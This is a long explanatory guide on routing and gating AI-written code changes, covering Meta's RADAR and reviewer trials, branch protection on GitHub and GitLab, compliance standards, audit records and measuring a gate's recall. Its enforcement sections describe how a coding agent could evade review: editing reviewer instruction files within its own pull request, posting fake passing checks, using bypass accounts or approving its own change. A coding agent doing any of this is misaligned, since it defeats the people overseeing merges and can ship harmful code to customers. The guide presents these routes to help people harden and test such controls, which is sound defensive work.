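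Each organisation within Meta can adjust these rules. One, called OrgA in the paper, set its risk threshold for bot changes so loosely that it effectively bypassed the score and relied on the model reviewer. (Elsewhere, the paper gives OrgA's thresholds as P50 and P20, so it is unclear which rule applied when.) Bypassing the score could let through many more harmful changes. In Meta's earlier test, the half of changes scored safest contained 11.5% of those that caused incidents. If a model reviewer missed 40% of harmful changes, an invented figure, and its misses didn't depend on the score, 4.6% of harmful changes would get through both checks, compared with 40% through the model reviewer alone. Comparing OrgA with stricter organisations would help to show what the score contributes, but Adams and colleagues report safety results only for all organisations together.

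### What RADAR's safety record shows

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The revert rate for RADAR changes was one third of the rate for changes outside the system, and the incident rate was one fiftieth. Both differences were statistically significant.

The paper gives no incident counts. As a rough estimate, if other changes caused incidents at the 0.17% rate from the earlier test, one fiftieth of that rate would mean about 18 incidents among all the changes RADAR reviewed.

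The revert and incident rates are per reviewed change, but about 38% of reviewed changes did not merge through RADAR, and a change that never merges can't cause an incident. If all the reverts and incidents came from the 331,720 merged changes, the revert rate per merged change would be a little over half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes. This assumes that the comparison group's rates are already per merged change, which the paper doesn't make clear.

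The larger problem is that RADAR chooses its own changes. It accepts those that look safe and passes the rest to people, so its changes should fail less often even if its review catches nothing. The following invented numbers show how large a gap this selection can produce:

| Invented month | Automatic route | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Changes that would cause an incident without review | 5 | 400 |
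| Share of those that review catches | 20% | 50% |
| Incidents | 4 | 200 |
| Incidents per 100,000 changes | 8 | 400 |

The automatic route has one fiftieth of the incident rate, although its reviewer is much worse at finding faults.

Automation could still be the right choice in this example. If people had also reviewed the 50,000 low-risk changes and caught half the faults, 2.5 incidents would have occurred on average instead of 4. At ten minutes a change and $100 an hour, those reviews would have cost about $833,000, or $556,000 for each incident prevented. A company would do better to spend that money reviewing riskier changes unless its incidents are extremely expensive. To decide, it needs to know how many extra incidents the automatic route causes, which RADAR's published results don't include.

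Selection produces a large gap in Meta's real data too. In the test of the risk score that preceded RADAR, the riskier half of changes had nearly eight times as many incidents as the safer half. The excluded code and the focus on routine tasks probably widen the gap further. The model reviewer may account for part of the rest, but these results can't show how much.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that the comparison isn't causal, but they still conclude that layered automation can relieve review "without compromising production safety". The record supports the narrower claim that Meta found a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents when they merge through RADAR. To compare the two kinds of review, Meta could take the changes that pass every check and randomly send half of them to a person. Incidents would be too rare to compare,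 so the trial would have to count reverts and the faults that people found.

According to a footnote, domain experts examined the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means they thought a human reviewer would not have caught the faults. If so, the automatic route may have led to very few extra incidents at Meta. But the experts were judging in hindsight what a colleague would have noticed, and the paper doesn't explain how they decided.

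The paper reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes, but no time can fall by more than 100%. If the figure means human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, RADAR's changes took about 77% less time. The paper also reports that the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. Simple changes would probably move faster under any system, so neither figure shows how long RADAR's changes would have taken with a human reviewer.

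Adams and colleagues don't name the model that writes RACER's changes or the one that reviews them, so it is unclear how independent RADAR's reviewer is.

### Extra review for the riskiest changes

Meta has also tested whether additional human review helps with the riskiest changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a five-week randomised trial on the 5% of changes that the Diff Risk Score ranked riskiest, excluding configuration changes. The usual review was used for 7,981 changes, and the other 7,813 received two additions.

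First, the system assigned an extra reviewer, chosen by a program that recommends colleagues for each change. Second, it warned authors who tried to merge without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason, such as an urgent repair. They could also meet the requirement by adding a plan for safe rollback, such as a switch that turns the new code off. For the faulty retry rule, a switch would quickly stop further double charges.

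| Result at Meta | Difference with extra review |
|---|---|
| Changes that the author abandoned | +13.1% |
| Changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Reviewers' comments | +6.2% |
| Versions of each change | +4.9% |
| Time reviewers actively spent on the change | +1.0% |
| Time from submission to merge | +0.5% |

All these differences are relative and statistically significant. If 10% of the risky changes had fallen below the threshold under ordinary review, about 11% would have with the additions. Formal rejections didn't increase significantly. Paraspatki and colleagues think authors read the comments and withdrew their changes themselves.

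Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than RADAR's record. The additions caused more discussion and revision, and took almost no extra time. But it isn't clear that they prevented any incidents. The risk score is only a model's output, and an author can sometimes lower it without removing the fault. An author who abandons a risky change may also submit the same code again in smaller pieces.

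The one per cent rise in reviewing time is surprisingly small for a system that adds a reviewer to every change. If the figure covers all reviewers together, either the extra person usually read very little, or the others read less because somebody else was responsible. If the others read less, that would be a reason not to add reviewers freely.

Paraspatki and colleagues report no incident counts and plan to connect their results to longer-term outcomes. At the incident rate Meta's earlier test found among the riskiest 5% of changes, the changes in each half of the trial would have caused about 70 incidents. A trial of this size could have detected a 50% fall in incidents but not a 10% fall.

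Engineers complained that the recommended reviewers often lacked the right background. Meta had trained the recommending program to predict who would respond rather than who would understand the change. The replacement program gives weight to recent work on the same files, earlier comments and collaboration with the author. In a second trial, which covered the riskiest 2.5% of changes over two weeks, the reviewers it recommended wrote 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more changes than those the old program recommended. Active reviewing time rose by 10.8%, but the share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold didn't change significantly.

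More acceptances don't necessarily mean better review. The new program's training gives 55% of the weight to measures of how closely the candidate has worked with the author. A close colleague probably knows the background, but may also share the author's assumptions and find it awkward to object.

### When human approval becomes a formality

Meta's trials don't measure how well people read a very large change, or the last of many in a day, and there is little evidence on this. Paraspatki and colleagues cite research linking review quality to reviewers' workload, seniority and motivation. They also cite studies in which the number of comments and the reviewers' experience correlated with later defects, but add that cause and effect are hard to establish. A study by He and colleagues found signs that reviewers read less thoroughly as their workload grew, but did not measure how many faults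 they missed as a result.

Bristowe, a practitioner, argues in *Code review is theater now* that nobody can properly evaluate a 40,000-line change. He writes that splitting it into 4,000 ten-line changes doesn't help, because the reader took no part in the reasoning behind it and can check every piece without knowing whether the whole is right. He would put the requirements into automated checks that apply to all code, whoever wrote it.

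Bristowe works for Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing code, so his employer benefits if companies move checks into the release process. His example is also extreme, since the median change at the company He et al. studied was 61 lines. Bristowe cites an analysis by Faros AI in which incidents per change rose by 242.7%, but he doesn't say over what period or how the analysis linked incidents to changes. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that human review was the weak point.

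Approving code without reading it is also older than AI coding. Beck, in *Party of One for Code Review!*, admits that he has approved changes because he didn't have time to understand them. He traces the problem to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM published a method of inspecting code with assigned roles, checklists and measurements. Beck says hardly anyone followed it because it was too much work, and that the casual review that replaced it was often too shallow. The code review vendor CodeRabbit sponsored his newsletter at the time.

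Bristowe and Beck both want people to keep some role. Bristowe thinks reviewers are good at noticing when a whole approach is wrong, and that junior engineers develop judgement by reading other people's code. Beck misses having a colleague who disagrees with him, and finds that explaining his thinking aloud improves it. The benefits they describe appear in conversation and early in the work, so a company may get more from having two people discuss the design of a payment rule than from having a second person approve the finished code.

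Automatic merging also means engineers learn less about each other's code. Adams and colleagues say their network analysis shows an acceptable balance for now, because RADAR's changes differ from the ones people usually review. They warn that this may change as the system covers more of Meta's code.

The other argument for keeping a person is accountability, because somebody must be able to refuse a change and somebody must answer for it if it fails. A reviewer who approves forty changes without reading them is responsible on record but gives no protection against bad changes, and the company may then blame that reviewer for a failure that the workload made likely. Letting low-risk changes merge automatically under a rule with a named owner is more honest. For an AI task template, the owner should be someone who can switch the template off and whose team repairs whatever it breaks.

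Automatic merging can also improve the remaining human reviews. If reviewers have 100 hours for 1,000 changes, each change gets six minutes. If 600 merge automatically, the other 400 can get 15 minutes each. Adams and colleagues hope RADAR will shift attention to riskier changes, but they don't report whether reviewers spent more time on them. If a company uses the saved hours to produce more code, reviewers will be back to six minutes per change once 1,000 changes need human review.

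### Routing by risk, authorship or seniority

Sending every AI-written change to a person would be simpler, but it would treat a corrected comment like a permission edit. It would also save little work where most code comes from AI, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, because nearly every change would still wait for a reviewer. Engineers who want to avoid the wait would also have a reason to leave off the AI label.

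RADAR's treatment of templates shows that knowing the source of a change is still useful. A template's track record, or the fact that a fixed program made the edit, helps predict whether the next change is safe. Knowing only that AI wrote the change doesn't help much, because the category is too broad.

Another rule would require a senior engineer to approve changes by junior colleagues. Suppose a team has 10 senior and 40 junior engineers, and each submits 40 changes a month. Each senior engineer must then approve 160 junior changes a month, or about eight per working day. If they have two hours a day for this, each change gets 15 minutes. If junior engineers' changes are as risky as everyone else's, this review covers 80% of harmful changes.

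The team could instead send the riskiest half of all 2,000 changes to the senior engineers. Each engineer would review five changes a day and have 24 minutes for each. If the team's risk score worked as well as the best model in Meta's earlier test, that half would contain 88.5% of the harmful changes. The senior engineers would review fewer changes, spend longer on each and still cover more of the harmful ones, including those written by other senior engineers.

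The comparison depends on a good risk score, which a small company may not have. Junior engineers' changes may also be riskier than average, although author experience added almost nothing to Meta's regression when the other features were included. A company without a score can get some of the benefit by listing the files and services where a failure would do serious damage.

Seniority is also an imperfect guide to choosing a reviewer. In Meta's second trial, the newly recommended reviewers became more involved, although reviewers' average length of service didn't change significantly. Recent knowledge of the code may therefore matter more than rank. A senior engineer who has never worked on payments may miss a double charge that a junior member of the payments team would notice. Rank matters more when a reviewer has to refuse a change that a manager wants released, but the company can give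 the reviewer explicit authority to block it.

### Routes for five example changes

Riskier changes should get more human attention, and the kind of fault a change might contain should determine who reviews it. The table applies this to the four examples from earlier sections and to the unused function. Each change must also pass the build, the existing tests and the usual scans.

| Change | Main danger | Route | Needed before merging |
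|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted AI template deletes an unused function | Other code uses the function in a way the search missed | Automatic, after a delay | A low risk score, a clean model review, and a template within its daily limit |
| A rename alters 900 lines in 60 files | Programs outside the repository still use the old name | Automatic if only this repository uses the name; otherwise the owners of the outside programs | A type check, and a search for outside users |
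| A new rule takes 10% off orders of $100 or more | The generator misread the request | The person who asked for the discount, then an engineer who maintains the pricing code | Agreed prices for orders below, at and above $100, written as tests |
| A payment request repeats when no answer arrives | The customer pays twice | A payments engineer who isn't responsible for delivering the change | A test in which the first response is lost and only one charge results |
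| A four-line edit alters a permission check | People can read documents they shouldn't see | An engineer outside the project who knows the access rules and can block the merge | Tests of all four combinations of workspace membership and account status, and a review by a second model |

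## Enforcing the decision in the source host

Sending payment changes to a payments engineer works only if the source host, the service that stores the shared code, blocks the merge until that engineer approves. GitHub and GitLab can both enforce this, but their default settings leave ways around it, some of which the author of the change can use.

### Protecting the main branch

The shared main version of the code is a branch, one of several parallel lines of edits in a repository. Unless it is protected, anyone with write access can change it without review. Protecting the branch means setting conditions that the host checks before it accepts an edit.

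GitHub can enforce the merge decision through branch protection rules or the newer rulesets. Branch protection rules don't apply to administrators by default, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, and only one can apply to a branch at a time. A ruleset exempts only the roles, teams and apps on its bypass list, and several can apply to the same branch. In an example from GitHub (2023), one ruleset lets a bot skip the tests, while a second, with no exemptions, still stops it from deleting the branch or merging without a pull request.

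Among the conditions in GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a payment service would need at least these:

- Every edit must arrive through a pull request.
- Required checks, such as the build and the tests, must pass.
- A member of the payments team must approve any change to payment files.
- An approval lapses if the edited lines change afterwards.
- Only named people can dismiss a reviewer's objection.

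A code owners file, which assigns parts of the code to people or teams, can satisfy the third condition. Approval from any one owner is enough. A separate rule can require a set number of approvals from each of up to 15 teams, but if a team's number is zero, the team is listed on the change and doesn't have to approve it. Without the last condition, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection of a reviewer who isn't available.

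Comments are a weaker way to block a merge. Both hosts can require engineers to resolve every comment before merging, but an author can mark a comment as resolved without fixing anything. GitLab's *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review*, a proposal on the company's issue tracker, describes this problem with GitLab's own AI reviewer. A model reviewer that is allowed to block merges should therefore report its objection as a failed required check.

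By default, a GitLab merge request (a proposed change) can't be approved by its author. However, GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* explains that the author can, also by default, edit the approval rules for that merge request and remove this restriction. An administrator can turn on a setting that prevents such edits. If the setting covers only one project or group, project maintainers can still edit the project's own list of rules. GitLab's *Merge request approvals* describes settings that apply to a whole installation and that maintainers can't override.

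By default, anyone who has added code to a GitLab merge request can also approve it. If the project has no default approval rule, any user can approve it, according to GitLab's *Merge request approval rules*. GitLab includes these approval settings only in its paid tiers, and GitHub's rulesets cover private repositories only on paid plans.

### One payment change, account by account

Suppose an engineer has asked an AI agent for the retry rule, and the first version can charge customers twice. A company can divide the work on this change among separate accounts:

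| Account | Task | Access it needs | Access to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Writes the code and opens the pull request | Write access to its own branches | Approval, bypass rights, live payment keys |
| Test runner | Builds the code and runs the tests | Read access to the code, and a fake payment processor | Write access to the code, live payment keys |
| Gate app | Combines the results into one required check | Read access, and permission to post results | Write access to the code, approval |
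| Payments engineer | Approves the change | Write access, and membership of the payments team | Permission to edit the rules |
| Engineer who merges | Adds the approved change to the merge queue | Write access | Bypass rights |
| Rule administrator | Edits the rules and the bypass lists | Permission to edit the rules | Approval of payment changes, control of the audit records |

The rule administrator is the weak point, because anyone who can edit the rules can also remove them. Every rule change should therefore alert a second person.

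When GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot, changes code, GitHub by default doesn't run tests or other automated workflows until a person approves the run, because workflows may have access to passwords and keys. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises particular care with edits to workflow files. Administrators can turn off the approval requirement, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains. Turning it off seems reasonable if the test runner has no access to sensitive credentials, and it saves engineers from an approval they might soon give without looking.

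The lost-response test finds two charges, so the gate app posts a failed check and GitHub blocks the merge. The agent adds the missing identifier, and the new version passes.

A payments engineer from outside the project then reads the fifteen lines and approves them. If the agent adds a log message afterwards, GitHub withdraws the approval because the diff has changed. Even a log message needs another review, since it might print customers' card numbers.

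Finally, an engineer puts the change in a merge queue. GitHub tests it together with the latest version of the main branch and any changes ahead of it in the queue, and merges it if the checks pass. The release can require a separate approval, and a setting announced in GitHub's *Actions* (2023) stops the person who started a release from approving it.

If a coding tool instead runs under the engineer's own account, the host records the engineer as the author and can't distinguish the agent's edits from the engineer's. The agent may also be able to do whatever the engineer can, including approving colleagues' changes. A separate account for the agent avoids both problems, but the host may then treat the engineer who assigned the task as an independent reviewer.

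### Approval by the person who assigned the task

An engineer who asks Copilot, GitHub's own agent, for a change can approve it, but GitHub doesn't count that approval towards the required number, so somebody else must approve the change too.

GitLab's approval settings depend on who created a merge request and who added code to it, and none is specific to agents. If an agent does both under its own account, these settings alone wouldn't stop the engineer who assigned the task from approving the result. This could happen with GitLab Duo Developer, a coding agent that users can assign to a task or call from a discussion. GitHub documents its rule only for Copilot, so a company that uses another supplier's agent on GitHub should also test whether the rule applies.

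A company can close the gap by requiring two approvals on agent-written changes. Or the gate app can look up who assigned the task and fail its check unless someone else has approved the change.

### Whether AI approvals count

Copilot's reviews don't count towards required approvals by default. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit approvals that do count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new edits cancel Copilot's approval.

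GitLab's reviewer, GitLab Duo, can approve a merge request when it finds nothing to comment on. This feature is in beta, and as of June 2026 the approval did not count towards the required number, according to GitLab's *Code Review Flow*. GitLab's *MR Code review* explains that Duo's comments can still block a merge, just as human comments do, in projects where engineers must resolve every thread first. A proposal on GitLab's issue tracker would let companies count Duo's approvals, but it recommends that regulated companies treat Duo as advisory and keep human review.

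It is unclear from the announcement and GitHub's guide to Copilot review whether Copilot's approval counts when Copilot also wrote the change. If it does, and the repository requires one approval, the retry rule could be merged without any person having approved it. Copilot might also miss mistakes in review that it made when writing the code. Administrators should test whether its approval counts before enabling the feature, and should not let Copilot approve changes to payment or permission files.

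### Configuration errors and how to find them

A ruleset that looks complete can still let untested changes through, because GitHub accepts a required check if its result is successful, skipped or neutral. Suppose the payment tests are skipped unless a change touches the payments folder. If the retry rule is in a shared networking folder, a change to it skips those tests, and GitHub can still allow the merge. The gate app should therefore pass a change only if every expected test ran and succeeded.

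Results can also belong to an older version of the code. GitHub keeps approvals after new edits unless an administrator sets it to dismiss them, whereas GitLab removes them by default. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, a policy from an open-source security foundation, warns that without re-approval an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge. GitHub recommends dismissal for teams worried about unapproved code, but it also offers a looser option that keeps old approvals and requires one from somebody other than the last person to edit the change. Risk scores and model reviews can go out of date in the same way, so the gate app should record which version each one applies to and reject it for any other version.

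Rebasing a GitLab merge request rewrites its history so that it starts from a newer version of the main branch. If someone other than the original committer does this, GitLab may record that person as the committer. The original committer might then be able to approve the code.

An author may also be able to edit the reviewer's instructions in the change under review. Copilot reads its instructions from the branch with the new code, not from the main branch. GitHub says this is convenient because teams can test new instructions before merging them. But an agent could submit the faulty retry rule in the same pull request as a line telling the reviewer to ignore retry code.

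These instructions can be in several files, including AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and REVIEW.md. An owner outside the project must approve any edit to those files, the workflow files or the list of code owners, and Copilot should not be able to approve those edits. The gate app's own settings are safest in a separate repository.

On GitHub, any person or app with write access can post a result for any check, so a coding agent could falsely mark the payment tests as passed. Administrators can prevent this by naming the app that must post each result. A dedicated gate app is a better choice than GitHub Actions, GitHub's general workflow service, because many workflows can post results through Actions. GitHub also warns that jobs with the same name in different workflows can produce ambiguous results.

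Broad exemptions can undo all these controls. GitHub exempts administrators by default. GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* describes a feature that lets chosen automated accounts bypass approval policies, for example to update version numbers. A coding agent that shares one of these accounts can bypass the policies too.

Rules can also change without anyone at the company editing them. When GitHub released a code-quality product in July 2026, enabling it created a ruleset that automatically requested Copilot reviews. GitHub (2026) reversed this after users objected. That ruleset only added a reviewer, but a more serious earlier fault let users merge without an approved pull request into branches that required reviews, until GitHub (2023) changed how it counted approvals.

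Two changes can also pass every test separately and fail together. Suppose one change makes the payment library resend an unanswered request up to three times, and another makes the checkout page do the same. Either change alone produces at most four requests per order. With both, each of the checkout page's four attempts can produce four requests, for a total of up to 16. A test that allows at most four requests would pass with either change alone and fail with both.

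GitHub's strict setting for required checks makes each branch include the latest version of main before it merges, so the checks can catch faults that appear only when changes are combined. After every merge, though, developers must update the other waiting branches and run the tests again. A merge queue does that work automatically. It can also merge changes in groups, and GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes an option to require passing checks only for the combined result. With that option, a change that fails on its own can merge if a later change in the group repairs it. If somebody then reverts the later change, the fault returns.

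A team can look for all these errors in a test repository with the same rules, by attempting merges that should fail:

| Attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Submit a change that causes the payment tests to be skipped | The host blocks the merge |
| Edit a change after its approval | The approval disappears |
| Weaken the reviewer's instructions within a change | The owner of the instructions must approve |
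| Post a passing test result from the coding agent's account | The required check remains incomplete |
| Approve an agent's change as the person who assigned it | The host still requires another approval |
| Push to the main branch as an administrator | The host refuses the push |
| Queue two changes that break a test only in combination | At most one of them merges |

The team should repeat these attempts whenever the rules or the host's features change. Between attempts, a program can compare the live settings with the intended ones. Minder's *Branch Protection Rules* describes ready-made checks for this, including one that a branch requires approval from code owners and one that it dismisses old approvals.

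### What outside rules require

Standards and laws differ on whether a reviewer has to be a person. SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, is the clearest. At the highest source level in version 1.2, two trusted persons, defined as humans, must agree to each change to a protected branch. They can be the submitter and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an AI agent submits the retry rule under its own account, two people must approve it. One person's approval plus Copilot's would not be enough, even if GitHub counted both.

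PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, applies to the service if it handles card data. Version 4.0.1 requires companies to review custom software before release, either manually, automatically or both. Under Requirement 6.2.3.1, a manual reviewer must be someone other than the author and must know about code review and secure coding, and management must give approval before release. The standard doesn't require an automated reviewer to be independent of the author, which is odd if a model can review its own code.

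A model could therefore do the code review that PCI DSS requires. But Requirement 6.5.1 also requires documented approval from authorised parties for production changes. A company that wants to treat a model's approval as sufficient should ask its PCI assessor first.

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for American federal systems, which many companies also use. Its control on separation of duties, AC-5, requires an organisation to document which duties it divides among individuals and to set access rights accordingly. AC-5 doesn't specifically require code review, so a model may do the technical check. The control is meant to prevent anyone from abusing access without a second person's help. An engineer who can instruct the coding agent, edit the model reviewer's instructions and merge the result could still abuse that access alone, however many models take part. In its discussion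 of the control, NIST also says that people who administer access should not administer the audit functions.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) requires the management of companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting, but it doesn't prescribe a method of code review. Auditors typically test how a company controls changes to the programs used in its financial reporting, including who authorised a change, how the company tested it and who could put it into production. An automated reviewer could be part of that control if management can show the auditor that it works. Meta's RADAR system, however, leaves all changes to such programs to people.

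Some regulations also require electronic signatures. GitLab can make approvers log in again or enter a password before they approve, which supports signatures under rules such as the US regulation CFR Part 11. This also makes it harder for an agent running under an engineer's account to approve a change, if the agent can't get the password.

### Emergency merges

Suppose the faulty retry rule has reached production and is charging customers twice. A rollback may be the fastest remedy, and it doesn't need a merge. If engineers do need to merge a repair before the ordinary review is possible, they can follow a procedure agreed in advance:

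1. The engineer on call opens an incident record and explains why the ordinary route is too slow.
2. A second person agrees and adds the engineer to an emergency team that normally has no members.
3. The engineer submits a pull request that contains only the repair, and the build and the fastest payment tests run.
4. The engineer merges the repair, which automatically alerts the payments team and the rule administrator.
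5. The second person removes the engineer from the emergency team within an hour.
6. By the end of the next working day, a payments engineer reviews the merged code and the full tests run. If the repair fails either, the team replaces it.

On GitHub, two layered rulesets can support this procedure. One requires approvals and the slow tests, and has the emergency team on its bypass list. The other requires a pull request, the build and the fast tests, and nobody can bypass it. Whoever can add members to the emergency team effectively controls the bypass, so the engineer on call shouldn't have that power. An AI agent can write the repair, but its account should never be on the team.

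A company should review each emergency merge. If a team needs one every week, its normal merge process is probably too slow for urgent work, and engineers will keep looking for ways around it.

### A record that an auditor can follow

Months later, an auditor may ask who approved the retry rule. GitHub's rule insights provide part of the answer by showing whether a change passed, failed or bypassed the rules, who approved or rejected it, and the results of its required checks. Other programs can also access this information. GitHub (2024) links each change in a merge queue to the account that added it.

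For an AI-written change, the company also needs to record who gave the agent its task and which models wrote and reviewed the code. The complete record for the retry rule might contain:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the change? | The engineer's name and the original request |
| What wrote it? | The coding agent's account, and the model and version |
| Which code did the gate judge? | The identifiers of the approved version and the merged version |
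| How did the gate assess it? | The risk score and threshold, and each test or model review with its result and the app that posted it |
| Who or what approved it? | Each approver's account, whether it belongs to a person or a model, and the time |
| Who started the merge? | The account that added the change to the queue |
| Which rules applied? | A copy of the rulesets and bypass lists at the time |
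| Did anyone bypass a rule? | No, or the person, the reason, the incident number and the later review |

The gate app can write this record at each merge and send it to storage that neither developers nor rule administrators can edit. The company should also export the host's audit log, which records changes to the rules, and keep it as long as auditors may need it.

Someone outside the team can test the records by picking a merged change at random and trying to find out who or what approved it without asking the engineers involved. The records should also show whether the payments engineer approved the same code that merged. If they don't, the company can't prove that the person with the right knowledge approved the code that reached its customers.

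## Checking the gate itself

A complete record can show that a change followed the rules, but not that the rules catch faults. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a gate that used repeated model review so that a maintainer could focus where attention was needed. Nobody recorded the maintainer's time, how closely the maintainer read or how many faults got past the gate, so it is unknown whether the gate saved any attention.

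To measure what its gate misses, a company has to identify some faults independently of the gate. It can take faults from past incidents, plant them, search for them by hand or wait for them to appear in production. Each source yields more of some kinds of fault than others, so the resulting estimates will differ.

### Running the gate without power to block

In shadow operation, the gate records a verdict on every change while the existing process still decides what merges. This is the easiest time to learn what happens to the changes the gate would hold, because those outcomes can't be observed once it starts blocking.

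*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a shadow trial of a monitor that checks the output of a language-model system rather than code changes. On its first run, a rule against repeated boilerplate text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. If the monitor had been able to block output, this false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without flagging anything.

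Those quiet days are good evidence that the constant false alarm was gone, but they don't demonstrate recall, because a monitor that never flags anything would produce the same record. In a separate test of recall, the monitor caught six out of six known failures. But a monitor that catches only 61% of failures would still have a 5% chance of catching all six.

A merge gate therefore needs a shadow period long enough to include a useful number of faults. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 changes a month, only 20 would cause an incident. Incidents alone would give the company very little to measure, so it should also count the faults that reviewers find before the merge.

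Engineers shouldn't see the gate's verdicts during shadow operation, since a reviewer who knows about a warning will probably read the change more carefully. Even then, shadow operation can't show how people will behave once its verdicts affect merges. Authors may learn which descriptions get a change through, and reviewers may read less carefully because they expect the gate to catch mistakes.

### Replaying past incidents

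A company can get results sooner by running the gate on changes that caused past incidents. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reconstructed the pull requests behind past incidents and had OpenAI's Codex review each one as if it were new. It then asked the engineers who owned the incidents whether Codex's comments would have made a difference. They said yes in more than 10 cases, about 22% of the incidents examined, according to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026).

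All these changes had already passed review, so the replay measured what the model could add to Datadog's reviewers. But OpenAI sells Codex, so it has an interest in the result, and the sample was small. If the result was 11 out of 50, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%. The engineers also already knew what had gone wrong when they read the comments, and hindsight can make a vague remark about missing tests look like a warning.

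A stricter replay would count a comment only if it identified the actual fault. It would also include harmless changes from the same weeks, because a reviewer that objects to every change would catch every incident. OpenAI doesn't report how often Codex objected to harmless changes.

The replay must give the model the repository as it stood before the merge. If the model can read the later repair, or was trained on it, the replay will overstate recall. Repeatedly adjusting the prompt until the gate catches the same 50 incidents will also inflate measured recall. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a partial remedy at Google, which tests its incident-response agents every night on a rolling set of recent incidents. A company could also hide some incidents from whoever writes the merge gate's prompt.

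### Planting known faults

Past incidents are scarce, but a company can plant as many faults as it likes. It could remove the identifier from a correct version of the retry rule, or replace "and" with "or" in the permission check, and submit the result to the gate. The share of planted faults that the gate stops is an estimate of its recall. The test should run in a copy of the repository with the same merge rules, so that a missed fault can't reach customers.

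The estimate depends heavily on which faults the company plants. In Song's cross-model experiment, Claude's fresh-session reviews found 48% of the planted factual errors but only 13% of the errors that involved missing context. Across all five error types, which were equally common, they found 27%, so planting only factual errors would have nearly doubled the estimate. Most of the material was documents and scripts, so the percentages may not apply to code, but estimates for code will also depend on the choice of faults.

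Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Changing one line of sound code often makes it contradict the lines around it, but when a generator misreads a discount rule, the code, tests and description may all be consistent with each other. If a model plants the faults, it may choose kinds that models detect easily. It is safer to base planted faults on ones that have escaped before than to invent new ones. If the gate does much better on planted faults than on replayed incidents, the company should rely on the lower figure.

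Precision is hard to measure this way because the original code may contain faults of its own. Song's scoring counted every finding that didn't match a planted error as a false alarm, even if it was correct. To measure precision, someone has to check the unmatched findings by hand.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of malicious and harmless changes in the test set. If 5% of the changes are malicious, a scanner that flags nothing is 95% accurate. Datadog reports that its scanner for malicious changes had an accuracy of more than 99.3% on a test set of several hundred changes, but a balanced accuracy of more than 93.5%, which gives malicious and harmless changes equal weight. Because the scanner almost never flagged harmless changes, that balanced accuracy means it could have missed up to about 13% of the malicious ones.

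### Auditing changes that passed

In a random audit, people re-examine some of the changes the gate let through. The audit can reveal kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant and that haven't yet caused an incident.

Suppose auditors check 300 passed changes and find nothing wrong. If 1% of all passed changes were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the share of bad changes is therefore about 1%. As a shortcut, the bound after a clean audit of *n* changes is roughly 3/*n*, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 changes. Each bad change found raises it:

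| Bad changes found | Upper bound after 300 audits | Upper bound after 3,000 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

Even 3,000 audits are too few to confirm a very low incident rate. In the earlier threshold example, 4 of the 9,000 changes released each day were harmful, a rate of 0.04%. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 clean audits, or $1.2 million at $200 each. Audits are better at detecting serious breakdowns. If a misconfigured rule made 5% of passed changes bad, an audit of 100 changes would almost certainly include at least one bad change.

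These bounds assume that auditors recognise every bad change they see. If they catch only half, a clean audit of 300 changes gives a bound of 2% instead of 1%. The company can measure what share they catch by planting unlabelled faults in the audit. This also gives auditors a reason to keep reading carefully when nearly every change is fine.

#### Sampling sensitive code more heavily

A simple random sample contains few changes to payments or permissions, where a missed fault does the most harm. Some of these changes pass as low risk. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that the company's model classifies 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. The rest may be harmless, but the model defaults to low risk when it finds no evidence of danger, so it will also pass changes whose dangers it doesn't detect.

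Suppose that 10,000 changes passed in a month and 500 of them touched sensitive code. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 sensitive changes. If 4% of the sensitive changes were bad, the sample would have a 54% chance of containing none of those bad changes. The company could instead audit 150 sensitive changes and 150 ordinary ones:

| | Passed | Audited | Bad changes found | Estimated bad changes |
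|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 500 | 150 | 6 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 150 | 1 | 63 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 7 | 83 |

Seven bad changes out of 300 is 2.3%, but that overstates the overall rate because sensitive changes made up half the sample. To correct for this, the company multiplies each group's rate by the number of changes in that group and adds the results. The estimated total is 83 bad changes, or 0.8% of all changes.

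Oversampling makes the estimate for sensitive code more precise and the overall estimate less so. The figure of 63 comes from one bad ordinary change, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 350. This loss of overall precision may be acceptable if a fault in sensitive code does hundreds of times as much harm as one in ordinary code.

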